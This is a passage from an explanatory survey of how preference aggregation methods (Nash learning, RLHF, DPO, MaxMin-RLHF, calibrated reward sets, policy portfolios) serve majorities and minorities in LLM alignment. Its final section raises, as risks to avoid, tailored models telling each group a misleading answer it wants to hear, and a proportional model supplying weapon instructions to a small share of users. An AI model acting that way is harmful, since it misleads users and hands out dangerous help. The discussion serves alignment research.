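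Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(t / 2) × (1 + e^(−t)) / (1 − e^(−t)).

For large t this is about half of t. At t = 4.6 it is 2.34, so the best possible guarantee is about 43 percent of the achievable average. Nash learning reaches this limit exactly, and the proof takes three steps:

1. The equilibrium at least breaks even against every other policy, including the one with the highest average utility.
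2. Let L be the steepest slope of σ, which is 1/4, and let ℓ be its average slope between 0 and t. Then the win rate of one policy over another is at most 1/2 + t × (L × the first policy's average utility − ℓ × the second's).
3. Since the equilibrium's win rate against the best policy is at least 1/2, L times the equilibrium's average utility must be at least ℓ times the best policy's. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula above.

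RLHF has weaker guarantees. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the shortcut that skips the reward model, has the same bounds because the two methods are equivalent in this analysis. Here are the bounds at t = 4.6:

| | No limit on how far the policy can move | Policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between 2.34 and 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with t, or without any limit |

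The 5.5 is the square of 2.34. RLHF ranks responses by average win rate, so the proof has to compare both the chosen response and the best one with the whole pool, and each comparison loses a factor of 2.34.

The exponential result requires a mismatch between the responses being compared and those the starting model produces. In the paper's example, most comparisons involve a response *c* that the starting model hardly ever produces. The policy must stay near the starting model, so it can only choose between *a* and *b*. Their scores depend almost entirely on how they did against *c*, so a tiny group that loves *b* can give it a higher score than *a*, even though *a* has a far higher average utility. The unlimited result requires developers to choose the two responses in each pair together rather than drawing them independently.

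A developer who collects comparisons on the starting model's own responses avoids the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case, which is the usual one. Their results give a reason to prefer Nash learning that doesn't depend on majority cycles, but the results concern worst cases and don't measure how much satisfaction real users lose. They also assume that everyone has the same t, whereas some people in the experiment with tilted bars were up to six times as sensitive as others.

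### Giving minorities a share

Liu and colleagues value the mixed equilibrium as a way to preserve minority preferences, especially when people ask for opinions rather than facts. But the equilibrium is mixed only when there is no Condorcet winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a counterexample in which two groups of almost equal size want different responses. If 51 percent want A and 49 percent want B, both RLHF and Nash learning produce A every time when no penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model.

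One remedy is to train the model to match a target distribution that gives every response some probability. If Bradley–Terry holds, a natural target gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is its score. In the 51–49 case, the model would then give A 51 percent of the time and B 49 percent.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked whether a different payoff could make the equilibrium match such a target. A developer could replace the share of people who prefer a response with some function of that share, such as the log-odds. It is easy to make the equilibrium follow majorities this way. If there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium always gives it as long as the payoff for losing a comparison is lower than for a tie and the payoff for winning is at least as high.

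Shi and colleagues prove that no payoff meeting their conditions always makes the target the only equilibrium. The payoff must be the same constant whenever both players submit the same response. When the responses differ, it must be a smooth function of the ratio between their target probabilities, since comparisons reveal only that ratio. The same function must also work for every target and any number of responses.

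The proof allows an exception if the developer knows the number of possible responses, n. Let the payoff for playing response i against response j be −π\*(j)/π\*(i), where π\* is the target, plus n if i and j are the same. Suppose one player draws responses from the target and the opponent always submits j. Each of the n responses contributes −π\*(j) to the first player's average payoff, for a total of −nπ\*(j). The bonus for matching adds nπ\*(j), so the average payoff is zero whichever j the opponent picks. But nobody knows n for a language model, and it is enormous.

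The theorem covers only games without a penalty for leaving the starting model. By the earlier formula for its best policy, RLHF with a penalty matches the target exactly if β is 1 and the starting model gives every response the same probability. Real starting models are far from even, but Shi and colleagues cite a modified form of RLHF that still matches the target. A reward score therefore works better for this purpose than an unpenalized game.

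Proportional shares can, however, lower average satisfaction. Suppose 60 percent of users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 1. Always giving A produces an average value of 0.6. Giving A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time lowers the average to 0.52, because the larger group gets what it wants 60 percent of the time and the smaller group 40 percent of the time.

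### Knowing who is asking

On the car panel, suppose each group values its favourite reply at 1, its second choice at 0.5 and its last choice at 0. Group 1 ranks the replies A, B, C, group 2 ranks them B, C, A, and group 3 ranks them C, A, B. Here is what each group gets on average:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, always A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One model, even mix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
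| Three models, assigned at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three models, each matched to a group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One model that knows the user's group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each reply is one group's favourite, another's second choice and the third's last choice. Average satisfaction is therefore 0.5 under every policy that ignores who is asking. Mixing the replies makes the result fairer but doesn't raise that average.

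Matching three models to the groups doubles the average, but only because each user's group is known. A single model given that information does equally well, and without it three models do no better than one. Partial information also raises the average, to 0.7 if a model predicts the user's group correctly 60 percent of the time and its errors are split evenly between the other two groups.

The gain doesn't depend on a cycle either. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give an example with two equally common types of user who want opposite responses. Any fixed mix of the two responses averages 0.5, while a policy that knows the user's type averages 1. They point out that chatbots with user accounts already have relevant information, such as custom instructions, settings and stored memories.

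Their method trains one policy that takes the user's groups into account. Because groups can overlap, training a separate model for every combination of 20 groups could require about a million models, most with hardly any data. Instead, the method keeps one mix of responses for each group and combines the mixes for the groups a user belongs to. It needs only one comparison per user, and the number of users it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. Smaller groups require larger samples, though. A group that makes up 1 percent of users needs about ten times as large a sample as one that makes up 10 percent.

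With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best fixed mix of responses for that group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response and the policy is allowed to give it, the distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the worst-case guarantee doesn't improve.

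Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. That group got roughly 93 percent of what its best fixed mix would have given, compared with about 78 percent with Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much easier than training a language model to adapt its answers, so the result is stronger evidence for the principle than for how well the method would work in a language model.

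### Several reward models, one policy

Developers can also keep several reward models while training only one policy. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between sorting the feedback into groups and fitting a reward model to each group. It then trains the policy to maximize the reward of whichever group is worst off, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

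In one paper's experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted a positive tone and a minority wanted brevity. RLHF with one reward model produced very positive text and ignored brevity. The paper also proves a lower bound on how far a policy trained on one reward falls short of the best policy for a given group. This minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population falls.

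On the car panel, the max-min policy is the even mix, the same as the Nash equilibrium, because any other mix leaves some group with satisfaction below 0.5. In the opening example, max-min produces a new policy, which gives A 45 percent of the time and B 55 percent, so both groups get 0.55. However, max-min ignores the size of the groups. If 99 percent of users want only A and 1 percent want only B, it gives each answer half the time, and average satisfaction is 0.5 instead of the 0.99 from always giving A. *MPO* (2025) adds the practical objections that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

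### Sets of rewards and policies

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a separate policy for each of several rewards. They want the set of rewards to be pairwise calibrated, meaning that it ranks any two responses in the same proportions as people do. If 70 percent of annotators prefer one response to another, rewards with 70 percent of the total weight should score that response higher.

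A set like this can represent the car panel's cycle, which a single score can't. Three equally weighted rewards, one for each group's ranking, reproduce all the two-to-one majorities exactly. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error a developer will accept. Finding a perfect match is computationally hard (NP-hard), so they add rewards one at a time and fit each to the remaining error.

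They trained up to eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Two to four rewards were enough to beat the best possible single reward, and the improvement levelled off at about six. But that baseline is weak, because it treats a single reward as predicting that everyone agrees with the majority. When people split 63 to 37 on a pair of responses, which was the average majority in one dataset, that prediction has a squared error of 0.137, compared with only 0.017 for predicting an even split. A Bradley–Terry reward model also predicts percentages, so it could do much better than the single reward in this test. The better argument for using several rewards is that they rank responses differently, so each can train a different policy.

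The method doesn't need to know who gave each answer, but it can't reliably recover the real groups. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so pairwise comparisons can't distinguish them, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and suggest asking people to rank larger sets of responses.

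They describe three ways to use the resulting policies. A system can let users choose one, pick one at random for each request, or collect answers from all of them and list or combine them. Picking at random has no advantage over a single model that randomizes among the same answers, but combining the answers can be better. Suppose a fourth reply to the car question gives a short verdict, the main costs and a brief question, and every group values it at 0.7. Each group then ranks it second, so it beats A, B and C by two to one. This makes it a Condorcet winner, and a single model can give it every time for an average value of 0.7.

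Portfolio methods choose a few policies so that every user has a good one available. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) presents an algorithm for language models with guarantees on both the number of policies and how closely they match what users want. A few policies can be enough. Suppose replies trade detail against brevity, the possible combinations form a quarter circle (detail² + brevity² = 1), and each user weighs the two qualities differently. One policy in the middle gives every user at least 71 percent of their best possible score. Two well-placed policies give everyone at least 92 percent, and three give 97 percent. With more qualities, a portfolio would need more policies.

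*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses portfolios for a different disagreement, over how much priority to give the worst off. Its policies range from one that maximizes the average result to one that maximizes the lowest group's result. In its experiments, a small portfolio included a nearly optimal policy for every position in between. The experiments used reinforcement learning problems such as disaster relief, not chatbots.

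A developer might try to get the variety of several models from one model by telling it which perspective to take. Halpern and colleagues object that models given such instructions often produce inconsistent answers or stereotypes. This is a reason to train for different perspectives, but the result could still be one model that adapts to its user, as Brodkey and colleagues propose.

### Objections to random and tailored answers

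A model that picks at random among several answers seems dangerous when a question has a right answer or a safe one. Nash learning partly avoids this problem, because the trained model can give a bad reply only if a majority prefers it to at least one of the best replies. A majority might prefer it if it sounds more confident.

Proportional methods have more trouble with this objection. If 5 percent of people want instructions for making a weapon, a model that matches preferences exactly would provide those instructions 5 percent of the time. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the most extreme rewards from a set without losing much calibration. They also say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested questions, although too many refusals make a model less useful and a neutral-sounding answer can still be biased.

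Random answers also treat people inconsistently. With the car panel's even mix, two users who ask the same question get different replies two thirds of the time, and so does one user who asks twice. A developer could make the random choice depend on the account and the question, so that a user who repeats a question gets the same reply. Each user's good and bad luck would still even out over many different questions. But two people would still get different advice for no reason that either could recognize, which matters more for a question about tenants' rights than for one about leasing a car.

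With tailored answers, each group gets its reply for a reason rather than by luck, but a model might tell each group what it wants to hear. Suppose the three groups disagree about whether a tax cut would pay for itself, and each prefers the reply that confirms its view. Three models, each matched to one group, would score a perfect 1 in the utility table, although at least two of the groups would probably be getting a misleading answer. Measuring user satisfaction can't detect this problem, since the misled users are satisfied.

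Halpern and colleagues reply that a small set of policies limits the risk of echo chambers because no policy is tailored to a single person's views. That prevents extreme personalization, but three policies are enough to create the problem in the tax example. A more direct safeguard is to let answers differ in length, tone and emphasis while holding them all to the same standards of accuracy and safety.
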